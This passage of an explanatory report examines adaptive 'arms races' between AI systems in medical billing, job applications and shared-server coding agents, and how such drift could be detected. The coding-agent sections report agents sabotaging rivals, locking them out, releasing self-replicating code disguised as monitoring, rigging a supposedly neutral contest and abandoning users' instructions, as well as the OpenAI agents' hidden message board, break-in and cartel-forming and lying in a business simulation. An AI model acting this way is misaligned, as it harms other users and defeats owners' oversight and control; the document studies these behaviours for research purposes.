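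The evidence that hospitals are responding to insurers consists of hospitals' statements about their motives. PYMNTS's *AI Deployed by Both Hospitals and Insurers in Payment War*, relaying a Reuters report, says that hospitals consider AI necessary to push back against insurers, and gives the hospital chain HCA Healthcare as an example. Pushing back could mean writing more appeals or attaching better evidence to a bill, neither of which involves exaggeration. Hospitals would also have a financial reason to search for diagnoses even if insurers never challenged one.

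If more downcoding does not lead hospitals to add diagnoses, the loop gain is zero however strongly insurers react. Spending would rise when hospitals installed their tools, insurers would respond with more checks, and the process would stop there. Researchers could test whether hospitals respond by following them after a large insurer introduced a downcoding program. It would be evidence of a full loop if hospitals with many of that insurer's patients then began adding diagnoses faster than hospitals with few.

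Any adaptation so far probably comes from people changing the tools. The American Hospital Association describes human checks on AI coding, and says insurers' downcoding programs use automated edits, which are rules that someone has to write. Neither it nor the Blue Cross association mentions a coding tool that retrains itself on insurers' denials, or a review tool that retrains itself on hospitals' latest bills. If people make the changes, each would take as long as buying software, revising a rule or renegotiating a contract, as with many of the repricing tools on Amazon. But a coding tool that learned from which bills insurers had paid could discover, without anyone asking it to, which doubtful diagnoses get through review.

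Some of the rise in spending is also intended. Vendors advertise higher revenue, and hospitals buy the tools partly to get it, so the first increase in billing after a purchase does not count as drift. The unintended part would be a continuing rise in diagnoses, challenges and appeals that leaves neither side better off. Whaley warned CNBC of such an "administrative arms race", in which both sides pay for expensive tools that have nothing to do with appropriate care. The evidence so far shows that both sides have adopted AI and suggests that insurers are responding to hospitals' coding, but it does not show that hospitals' coding has escalated in return.

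### Changing the payment rule

Insurers also add diagnoses when they are paid to do so. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for members with more serious recorded illnesses. In *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes*, the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reports that medical records did not support the diagnosis submitted by Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama in 247 of 271 sampled cases, each covering one member for one year. The auditors chose diagnoses with a high risk of error, so the 91% failure rate is not typical of the insurer's records. The payments were for 2018 and 2019, before generative AI. The payment rule creates the incentive to add diagnoses, whether it applies to hospitals or insurers.

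Wennberg and colleagues propose tying the severity of a case to objective clinical indicators and treatment. If, for example, anaemia raised the price only when the patient received a transfusion, the hospital in the bowel-surgery example would earn $10,000 for giving one, and some patients might receive blood they did not need. Requiring a certain haemoglobin level instead would avoid that danger and exclude many false diagnoses. Hospitals would still earn more for finding mild cases that met the threshold but needed little care.

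An insurer could also lower every price to offset the average growth in coding. In the bowel-surgery example, a rise in the complex share from 37% to 40% increases the average price from $23,700 to $24,000, and a 1.25% cut in all prices would reverse it. But this would penalize hospitals that did not exaggerate, just as the buyer in the earlier example penalizes honest sellers by discounting every seller's claims equally. A hospital that had stayed at 37% would receive about $296 less per stay, giving it a new reason to look for diagnoses. If many hospitals did so, the insurer would need another cut. Medicare makes a similar adjustment for Medicare Advantage. Federal law requires it to reduce insurers' risk scores by at least 5.9% to allow for their more intensive coding.

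Abolishing the tiers would remove the reward for an extra diagnosis, but hospitals would then lose money on patients with serious complications and might try to avoid them. Smaller payment differences between tiers would reduce both problems without eliminating either.

The American Hospital Association wants the government and Congress to stop insurers from systematically reducing payments on the grounds that upcoding is widespread. That would protect hospitals that code accurately and save them the cost of appeals. It would also weaken a check on hospitals that don't, while leaving the $10,000 reward in place. Mehmet Oz, who runs the Medicare agency, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term, but thinks later savings will make this worthwhile (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). Billing tools are unlikely to produce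 those savings while a single added diagnosis can still be worth thousands of dollars.

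## Job applicants' writing tools and employers' screening tools

Employers can ignore cover letters, whereas insurers cannot easily ignore the diagnoses on a hospital bill, because the price depends on them. Studies of an online labour platform suggest that employers began ignoring cover letters soon after applicants gained access to AI writing tools. If employers ignore the letters completely, applicants gain nothing by improving them, but employers lose the information they used to get from the letters.

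### What a tailored letter used to reveal

A cover letter tailored to a job takes time to write. Suppose it takes an able applicant 10 minutes and a less able one 30, and either would spend up to 20 minutes to improve their chance of being chosen. Only the able applicant will write one, so the letter is a signal of ability even if the job involves no writing. If a language model can produce the letter in seconds, both applicants will send one, and it will no longer distinguish them.

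*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies this change on Freelancer.com, where employers post short tasks and freelancers reply with a price and a written proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

A language model scored the proposals on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the writer had read the job post and avoided boilerplate, and these counted double. The other four were about relevant skills, experience, grammar and tone. Proposals that nearly copied another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. The total score ran from 0 to 18.

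Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. The same worker usually scored higher after spending longer on a proposal. Hired workers who had spent longer on their proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Tailoring therefore gave employers a rough indication of who would do the work well.

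### How employers responded

The table compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The later figures for scores and prices come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as one extra point | $9.21 | $3.30 |
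| Price cut that helps as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |

The value of an extra point on the tailoring score fell by almost two-thirds. The value of an extra standard deviation fell by only 42%, because scores had become more spread out. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference. Among hired workers, the score no longer predicted a five-star result, although time spent on the application still did. For proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, more time was associated with lower scores.

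*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined the launch of that tool on 19 April 2023. The tool writes a tailored proposal at one click. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it. The study covers 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing over eight months. It measured tailoring by how much vocabulary a proposal shared with the job post, with more weight on distinctive words.

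Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written the most generic proposals gained the most from access to it, which narrowed the differences between applicants. Over 75% of the AI-written proposals went out within a minute of the worker's click.

The link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that employers start with applicants) weakened by 52%. The drop appeared in the first month and was larger among employers who had hired on the platform before. The link weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Employers therefore seem to have discounted tailored proposals in general, as the buyer in the earlier example discounts honest sellers. However, some workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead.

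The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, a summary of past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%. The score did not become a noticeably better predictor of final offers, so the shift affected whom employers talked to more than whom they chose.

### The effect on who gets hired

Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. These figures do not show whether the same kinds of workers were getting the jobs.

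Galdin and Silbert used data from before ChatGPT to estimate each worker's ability and the lowest price at which the worker would take a job. They then simulated a market in which proposals revealed nothing about the workers. In this market, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Employers lost almost nothing overall, because lower wages made up for weaker workers.

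Able workers lost out partly because they tended to need higher pay. When employers could no longer judge ability from proposals, they relied more on price, and hiring of workers who were both among the most able and among the most expensive fell by 24%. Employers could not rely on reputation instead, because the visible differences between workers, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability.

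The 19% and 14% are therefore simulated rather than observed changes in hiring, although *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites the 19% as direct evidence. The simulation also removes all the information in proposals, but real employers in 2024 still gave them some weight, so the actual effect through this channel was presumably smaller.

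Experiments outside the platform had broadly similar results. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad et al., 2026) reports that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standardized passages that mattered little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites an experiment in which applicants' access to ChatGPT reduced screening accuracy by 4 to 9%.

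### AI on the employer's side

The employers in the platform studies mostly chose from a list of applicants themselves, but larger employers increasingly use software for the first selection. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from one supplier, Workday. One reason to automate is the rising number of applications. Cui and colleagues cite a 2025 report that applications on LinkedIn rose 45% in one year, an increase many observers attribute largely to generative AI.

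Employers could also try to reject AI-written applications, but Cui and colleagues describe current detection tools as unreliable. Recruiters make mistakes too. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted rejecting real candidates they had taken for AI. This figure doesn't measure how often the mistake happens, because it counts a recruiter who made it once the same as one who makes it every day.

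A screening model may also favour text that the same model wrote. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. They preferred their own text to another model's less consistently. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Telling the screening model to ignore a résumé's origin, or having it vote alongside smaller models, reduced its preference for its own text over human text by 17 to 63%.

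Pagan and colleagues tested what happens when every applicant uses AI. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote letters for 50 candidates, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the screening models were given only the letters, using the most favoured writing model raised an application's score by 0.45 points on average, and using the least favoured lowered it by 0.53. When the applications also included the CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12.

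These differences still affected some shortlists. In the worst combination, stronger candidates used a small free model and weaker candidates used one of the most favoured models. As a result, about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places, on top of the two or so who would have lost them if everyone had used the same model. The candidates had not really applied for these jobs, and the researchers had no data on how well anyone would have done the work.

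When letters were judged alone, all nine screeners rewarded similarity to the job advertisement more than any other feature. Some of that reward may be deserved, since a well-qualified candidate has more to say about the job. But this similarity is close to the tailoring that employers on Freelancer.com had learned to discount. An employer that uses such a model for the first selection could unintentionally start rewarding low-effort tailoring again. The models in these tests had no hiring results from which to learn that tailored letters had become less informative.

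### Whether applicants have responded in turn

The platform studies suggest that AI made polished proposals easy to produce, and that employers then gave them less weight and relied more on reputation when choosing whom to contact. For this to be an arms race, applicants would also have to change their behaviour in response to this shift by employers.

News reports suggest that some applicants are adapting their applications. Cawley (2026), in *Neither side thinks hiring is working*, describes young job seekers rewriting their CVs for fear of sounding like AI, and *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* describes applicants changing their files to get past automated screening. Neither article shows that employers then changed their screening again. Cui and colleagues followed the market for only about five months after the tool's launch and note that other responses could take longer.

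Applicants could also respond by applying for more jobs. On Freelancer.com, an average application in the later period was 45% as likely to succeed as one in the earlier period, so a worker would need to send about 2.2 times as many applications to win as many jobs as before. If everyone did this, the chance of success would fall again. Daniel Chait, who runs Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software to employers, describes a vicious circle of this kind, in which applicants flood employers with AI-written applications and employers use AI to reject them (Colliander, 2026, *AI-kapprustning på arbetsmarknaden*).

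The platform data give only limited support for such a circle. Total applications rose by 80% between the two periods, but 46% more workers applied, and the average worker sent only 23% more applications. Workers may have applied more because AI made applying easier, not because their chances had fallen.

So far, the two studies have measured adaptation only by employers, who changed how they read applications after a new tool arrived. Those employers were people, and neither study describes a writing tool that learned from their reactions. This is weaker evidence of co-adaptation between AI systems than the pricing experiments provide.

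### Ending the loop by ignoring the letter

The form that discounting takes also matters. The buyer in the earlier example subtracted a fixed amount from every claim, so one more point of exaggeration still raised the buyer's belief by a point. An employer can instead reduce the weight on the letter. Suppose an employer rates applicants by

w × letter + (1 − w) × work record

and lowers w from 0.4 to 0.1. One more point of polish now raises the rating by 0.1 instead of 0.4, so applicants have less reason to add it. At w = 0 they have none, and the loop gain is zero. Letters may stay polished because polish costs nothing. On Freelancer.com, average scores kept rising while employers gave them less weight, which could look like escalation to someone who tracked only the letters.

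In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) worked out when an employer should stop using material that applicants can exaggerate. In their model, the employer sees an applicant's record but not the applicant's other qualities, which some applicants can exaggerate more easily than others. As these differences grow, the best hiring rule gets closer to using the record alone, even if the employer can use a scoring formula of any complexity.

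For example, suppose applicants with the same record have a true quality of either 80 or 60, which the employer can't see. Each applicant has a limit beyond which exaggerating isn't worthwhile, and these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 10 points. If the employer requires a reported quality of 85, half of the 80s pass and none of the 60s do. If the limits instead range from 0 to 1,000 points, 99.5% of the 80s and 97.5% of the 60s pass. Raising the requirement to 1,070 would exclude every 60, but only 1% of the 80s would pass, and the effort of meeting the requirement would use up nearly all of the job's value to them.

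Qian and Yu therefore propose that the employer hire most people directly on their record and let some applicants with weaker records qualify through a demanding report. Their result assumes that, among applicants with the same record, skill at exaggerating is unrelated to skill at the job. They acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most, which casts doubt on that assumption.

Applicants with no work history suffer most when employers rely on it. Qian and Yu describe a related model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which employers give experience more weight as application materials become less informative, and turn away inexperienced applicants who would have done well. A fairly cheap extra assessment can give those applicants another chance. Freelancer.com shows employers many reviews of past work, so first-time job seekers elsewhere may lose more when employers stop giving weight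 to cover letters.

Employers can also replace the letter with something harder to fake. In *AI-assisted job applications move hiring's real test to the interview*, an expert interviewed by Wilson (2026) expects interviews to take over the letter's role. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites research by Jabarian and Reshidi in which applicants could choose between an AI and a human evaluator. Stronger and weaker applicants chose differently, so the choice itself gave information about their ability. Any replacement will stay useful only while able applicants find it easier than others do, and AI help during interviews could remove that difference too.

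## Coding agents with conflicting instructions on one server

In an experiment Anthropic published on 13 August 2026, AI agents on every side adapted to one another within four hours, whereas the people who adapted on Freelancer.com took weeks. The agents came to treat each other as saboteurs.

Anthropic ran three copies of one Claude model on virtual machines (simulated computers), using Claude Code, a tool that lets a model edit files and run commands. A fourth machine held an application's backend (the part that runs on a server), written in Python. Anthropic instructed each copy to move the backend to a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The instructions did not mention the other copies. Anthropic repeated the four-hour run 120 times for each of six Claude models.

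### From interference to sabotage

A conflict like this can start without any ill will. Suppose the Rust agent finishes first and puts its version into service. The Go agent then replaces it with a Go version, as its user asked. When the Rust agent next checks the server, its version is gone. It doesn't know that anyone else is working there, so it has to guess what happened.

Agents running every model quickly and wrongly assumed that someone was impeding them on purpose, an error that psychologists call hostile attribution when people make it. They began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals', and the sabotage grew more aggressive. Agents shut each other out of the server, wrote programs that kept stopping rivals' work, and released self-replicating malicious code, some of it disguised as another agent's. One Opus 4.8 agent planned to make its attack program look like routine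 system monitoring.

Protection and attack are hard to tell apart here because a program that keeps the Rust version in service has to keep the Go version out. To the Go agent, this looks like sabotage and seems to confirm that the first loss was deliberate. An agent that only reinstalls its version after losing it responds in kind, so the loop gain is about 1. If it also adds a safeguard that obstructs the other agents, the gain rises above 1.

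Hostility escalates more easily among three agents than between two. Suppose every hostile act affects both of the other agents, and each agent responds with b times the total hostility it just received. If all three start at the same level, each round multiplies the hostility by 2b. With b = 0.6, hostility grows by 20% a round, whereas between two agents it would shrink by 40%. Anthropic published no measure of how strongly the agents responded, so the actual value of b is unknown.

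### Adaptation without retraining

The agents on every side adapted entirely in context. An agent that was writing malicious code in the third hour differed from the one that had started the job only in its context: the files it had read, the results of its commands and its own earlier reasoning.

Nothing an agent learned carried over to the next run, so even after the agents in one run made peace, the next three copies of the same model started the conflict again. Within a run, a program that an agent had left running kept obstructing rivals after the agent changed its mind, so agents that wanted peace also had to stop the programs they had started.

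The conflict meets most of the definition of arms-race drift, since the agents had opposed instructions and responded to each other, and no user had asked for sabotage. It is less clear whether the change would last. Agents that kept notes between sessions might start the next one already convinced that another agent was hostile, although in Vaid's experiments a bad habit carried over much less through written notes than through a continuing conversation.

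### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution. In the fourth outcome, the agents never settled the conflict.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or not at all, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

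The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 runs, one agent first won by force, then undid the lockout, and a truce followed. Anthropic observes that Mythos-class models often locked out their rivals before resolving anything, because a more capable model can also take forceful action sooner. An hour-long lockout would still be a problem for the affected agent's owner, even if the run ended in a truce.

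The most capable models also did not always agree to truces most often. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, an outside commentary on the experiment, Sonnet 5 came second to Mythos 5 in truces, ahead of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that cooperativeness and general capability are separate traits.

Some agents gave up and refused to escalate further. Restraint by only some of the agents is not enough, however, because if two of the three give up, the most persistent one completes its migration.

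### What ended the conflicts

The successful agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. The server held some evidence for this, since a colleague with a different assignment would install a working backend in another language, while a vandal would have little reason to. Anthropic suspects that the older models escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do.

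Recognizing the conflict helped only if the other agents recognized it too. In many runs that ended well, agents left messages in the shared code, in files or in the notes accompanying each change. They apologized for malicious behaviour, explained the conflict, removed their harmful programs and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had "behaved badly".

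In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict themselves by holding a contest. They ran the same performance test on each language's version of the application, and the losers agreed to hand over the code. In one run, the Rust agent proposed the contest because Rust would probably win, which it called "self-serving but genuinely principled" in its reasoning. It looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to look as if it was shopping for a metric.

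The other two agents could sensibly accept a contest even if it were biased toward the Rust agent. Suppose half of all fights end with nobody winning, and each of the three agents is equally likely to win the rest. Each agent then has about a 17% chance of winning if they keep fighting. A contest that the Rust agent wins 60% of the time still gives each of the others a 20% chance.

But the losers' users had asked for Go or TypeScript, not for whichever version ran fastest. One might have chosen Go because the company's programmers know it, which a speed test doesn't measure. By keeping their promise to each other, the losing agents abandoned their instructions, and their users had never agreed to the contest. Asking a human to decide avoids this problem if someone is available. Anthropic describes a tension between wanting agents to work without supervision and wanting them to stop and defer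 when their instructions turn out to be ambiguous.

### Escalation without hostility

Agents can also escalate without treating anyone as an enemy. In another experiment in the same report, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the programs made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

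If three agents each send one request a second and the system picks requests at random, each gets a third of the slots. An agent gains by doubling its rate, which gives it half the slots and leaves the others a quarter each. Once all three have doubled their rates, they are back to a third each, with twice the traffic. This is a Red Queen dynamic, and to take part in it an agent needs only to notice that its jobs are waiting too long. As long as sending more requests carries no penalty, only the speed of the machines limits the escalation.

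It is uncertain how much of the flood came from agents responding to each other. Anthropic presents it as an example of conformity, the tendency of copies of one model to make the same choice in similar situations. In an early version of a different test, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. If every agent had chosen 30 requests a second from the start, the total would have been just as large without any mutual adaptation. A record of each agent's request rate over time would distinguish the two explanations.

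### A forced conflict between identical models

The experiment made conflict unavoidable because one backend cannot move to three languages at once. It therefore shows how these agents act in such a conflict, but not how often one arises. Anthropic says a behaviour it had observed in real deployment inspired the test, but gives no details of that case.

Agents often have ways to avoid each other, which this design removed. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of the changes they proposed to the shared code, but mostly by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files and abandoned many of their changes because of clashes. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted.

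Using three copies of one model may also have made the results more extreme. All the agents must agree to a truce, and copies that reason alike are likely to agree or refuse together. One Opus 4.6 agent among Mythos 5 agents might accept their offer of a truce, or it might lock them out before they could make one. The experiment did not include mixed groups, but in the pricing experiments the mix of models often changed the outcome.

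*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave 4 to 16 users an agent each and had the agents share a budget for overnight computing jobs. The budget could not cover every job, but the agents could message each other and compromise. OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and its Opus 5 never did. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human judgments.

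Restraint in that task did not guarantee restraint elsewhere. When agents arranged group meals and trips, at least one edit overrode a user's explicit request in 72% of Opus 5 runs, similar to the other models tested (65 to 77%). In the budget task, runs with interference without consent usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without interference, although the users whose jobs were stopped lost out. The counts do not separate first strikes from retaliation, so they are evidence of interference but not of an escalating loop.

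Competition for a shared resource can make agents stall as well as fight over it. In the budget task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents.

The study also shows that sending a message is not enough. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the user's request, but the message had entered its context before it acted in only 47 to 67% of runs. When the researchers reran failed bookings and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of runs, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. Similarly, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that letting pairs of coding agents message each other made almost no difference to their results. The peace offers on Anthropic's server may have worked partly because the agents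 left them in code their rivals were already looking at.

### What recent incidents add

The real incidents in Anderson's August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation involve too much cooperation between agents, whereas the agents in the server experiment cooperated too little. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI agents that should have worked independently set up a hidden message board, shared methods of attack and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it.

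The agents that ended their conflict on Anthropic's server read each other's notes and changed what they were doing in response. The same readiness to follow other agents seems to have helped misconduct spread in the OpenAI case. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so its influence on them is uncertain. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weakened refusals.

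Anderson warns that such failures can be correlated, because whatever in its context causes one copy of a model to fail is likely to affect other copies too. On a shared server, many agents could misread the same accident as an attack at the same time.

Training agents to avoid one of these dangers may worsen the other. OpenAI believes that agents deferred to the group partly because they had been trained to take assignments from a coordinating agent. Agents that hold more firmly to their own instructions would be harder to recruit but might fight harder over a server. As with Anthropic's tests of trust, no single level of deference suits every case.

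Anderson gives an example from Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in the simulation after Anthropic trained it on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 agents still sabotaged each other in the server experiment, so that kind of training cannot fully explain the turf wars.

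## How the drift could be detected

Anthropic could watch all three agents in the server experiment at once, but the owner of a deployed system usually sees only that system. The owner's most obvious measure is how well the system does against its current counterpart. Like the scores of the evolved robots, that measure can stay flat while both systems change a great deal.

A score against current rivals "cannot by itself certify progress", according to *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026). Averaging such scores over time can hide still more, such as a change in which side is ahead. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) describes an experiment in which the written rules of two factions of language-model agents, Blue and Red, evolved against each other for 30 generations. Blue led by 0.18 on average for the first 12 generations and Red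 finished 0.192 ahead, but Red's average lead over the whole run was −0.005, which looks like a standstill.

Testing one system alone doesn't help either, as profnath's harmless-looking pricing rule showed.

### Tests across time

A test across time pits a version of one system against a version of the other that it never met in use. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed such a test for competitive co-evolution, in which the best individual of each generation plays the best opponents of earlier generations. Nolfi and Floreano tested their robots against opponents from later generations as well as earlier ones.

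The next table gives invented results for a seller's program and a buyer's program, each saved in January, June and December. Each figure is the share of the seller's program's exaggerated claims that the buyer's program accepts as true.

| Steady escalation | January buyer | June buyer | December buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| January seller | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| June seller | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| December seller | 90% | 70% | 50% |

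The owners see only the diagonal of the table, where the figure is always 50%. Later sellers do better against the same buyer (down each column), and later buyers resist the same seller more (along each row), so both sides have adapted. If they were cycling instead, the diagonal would be the same but the rest of the table would differ.

| Cycling | January buyer | June buyer | December buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
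| January seller | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| June seller | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| December seller | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Here the December seller fools the June buyer but not the January buyer, whose old defence works again. If neither side had adapted, all nine figures would be 50%. If only the seller had adapted, the three rows might be 50%, 70% and 90% all the way across. The diagonal would then rise too, so the owners would notice.

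In a short test, cycling can look like escalation. Against the June buyer, the three sellers score 30%, 50% and 70% in the first table and 20%, 50% and 80% in the second, so both tables appear to show steady progress. The difference is visible only when January versions are paired with December versions. Averages cannot replace the full table, because every version in the second table averages 50%. Counting rock-paper-scissors triples, as Kumar and colleagues did, is another way to find cycles in such results.

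*Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of this kind on a GAN, using 20 saved versions of each network from one training run. Later generators fooled more of the discriminators, and the results tracked progress about as well as a standard measure of image quality. But the scores are relative, so they cannot be compared with scores from another tournament.

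Biologists have run similar tests on living organisms. For *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues used mud from a Belgian pond. Dormant eggs of the water flea *Daphnia magna* and spores of a bacterium that infects it had settled there in layers, each covering two to four years. The researchers revived both species and exposed the fleas to bacteria from the layer below (the past), the same layer, and the layer above (the future).

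On average, bacteria from the fleas' own time infected 65% of them, compared with 55% for past bacteria and 57% for future ones. This fits a cycle in which the bacteria adapt to whichever fleas are common and lose their advantage as the fleas change. The overall difference was statistically significant only in the first of two experiments, which used three bacterial samples per layer instead of one. Infection rates between contemporaries showed no trend over the years, but later bacteria reduced the fleas' fertility more, a change that tracking infections alone would have missed.

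The spacing of the samples affects what such a test can find. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, give a formula for the average infection rate in a simple cycle:

1/2 + K cos(C − 2πD/T) × [sin(πG/T) / (πG/T)]²

Here D is the time between the host and parasite samples, T is the length of a cycle, and G is the period that each sample pools together. K is the size of the swings, and C is the parasite's lag behind the host, expressed as an angle. Samples half a cycle apart can produce the *Daphnia* pattern, with a peak for contemporaries, if the parasite lags by less than a quarter of a cycle. Samples a full cycle apart give the same result as contemporaries. If two billing tools went through one cycle a year, a test on versions saved every January would detect no change. Pooling over half a cycle in each sample shrinks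 the swings to 41% of their true size, and pooling over a whole cycle erases them.

For deployed AI, the test requires working copies of both systems from several dates. To capture in-context adaptation, each copy must include the system's instructions, notes and memory. Each owner can save its own versions, but only a platform or supplier that runs both systems is likely to have a complete set.

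A model update can look like mutual adaptation. If both owners switch to a better language model, the new sellers will beat the old buyers and the new buyers will resist the old sellers, even if neither owner was responding to the other. Tests against unrelated opponents can help distinguish the two, because a general improvement should also appear in those tests.

### Frozen opponents as a regular check

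A simpler check is to keep a few frozen opponents and run the current system against them every week or month. Gandon and colleagues describe a biological version, in which researchers measured changes in the myxoma virus by infecting the same line of rabbits with strains from different years.

*PillagerBench* (2025) applied such a check to language-model agents. TactiCrafter, a system that plays team contests in Minecraft, played 20 episodes against an identical copy of itself while both learned. The researchers then measured its points margin against built-in opponents. In one contest, Mushroom War, the margin improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 episodes. In another, Dash & Dine, it fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20 episodes because the system had specialized in beating its own strategy. Scores between the two copies could not have shown either change, since identical players should break even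 on average.

Agents that do best against one set of frozen opponents can do badly against another. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares several training methods for a card game. Agents trained with A-plus did best against two fixed language models, which scored only 7.3% against them. But when all 20 trained agents played one another, the three A-plus agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th. Agents trained with another method, B-grpo, did worse against the language models but had an average rank of 5.4 among the 20 agents.

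Testing against a varied set of opponents and reporting each result separately both reduce this problem. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains simulated badminton players, warns that a player can be strong against recent opponents but vulnerable to an older style. The set also needs to be updated occasionally. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* gives explicit rules for when to replace a reference opponent, so that noise alone does not lead to a replacement.

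A company that has no copy of its counterpart's system could build an imitation from its own records, though the imitation might be as unreliable as the simulated buyers described earlier. A demand shock does not affect a test on fixed scenarios, but an update to the company's own model does, so the company should run the test just before and just after each update. A lower score may also be harmless if no real counterpart still behaves like the frozen one.

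### Comparing behaviour with an outside anchor

With an independent measure to compare claims against, investigators can test for drift using ordinary records, without a copy of anyone's system. In the earlier example of exaggeration and discounting, the buyer's belief never changed, but the exaggeration, measured by subtracting the true quality from each claim, grew from 5 to 20. The Blue Cross comparison of diagnoses with treatments is the same kind of test.

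The data needed to detect the drift are often split between the parties. A seller knows its production costs, and a buyer learns the quality after paying. A hospital has the full medical record, while the insurer sees mainly what the hospital billed. A marketplace could compare sellers' claims with returns and complaints.

A demand shock can separate behaviour from its anchor without any drift, as when a heatwave raises the price of fans but not their production cost. A change in the population of users can have the same effect. Suppose established sellers exaggerate by 5 points and new ones by 15, and neither group changes. If new sellers grow from 20% of the market to 60%, average exaggeration rises from 7 to 11. Following the same pairs of sellers and buyers over time avoids mistaking this rise for drift. A model update usually causes a sudden jump on a known date, whereas in an arms race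 behaviour should keep changing afterwards.

Senders can learn to exaggerate to an audience that never changes, so even a steadily growing gap does not show that the two sides are adapting to each other.

### Estimating the loop gain

One party can test whether its changes feed back to it by making a small deliberate change and measuring its own behaviour one round later. If bordeebook's program had added $10 to one day's price, its next price would have been $12.68 higher than otherwise, showing a loop gain of 1.268.

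Most prices also move for other reasons, so the owner has to repeat the change many times and average the results. If the next round's price normally varies with a standard deviation of $2, and the owner knows its usual average, n changes of size x estimate the gain with a standard error of

2 / (x√n)

Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 changes of $1, or 16 changes of $5. But larger changes cost more and may provoke a response that small ones would not.

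The owner can run this test with only its own records, because the change passes through the counterpart and back to the owner. Working out how much each side contributes to the gain also requires data on the counterpart's response. Competitors' prices are often public, but a hospital can only infer an insurer's review rules from the insurer's decisions.

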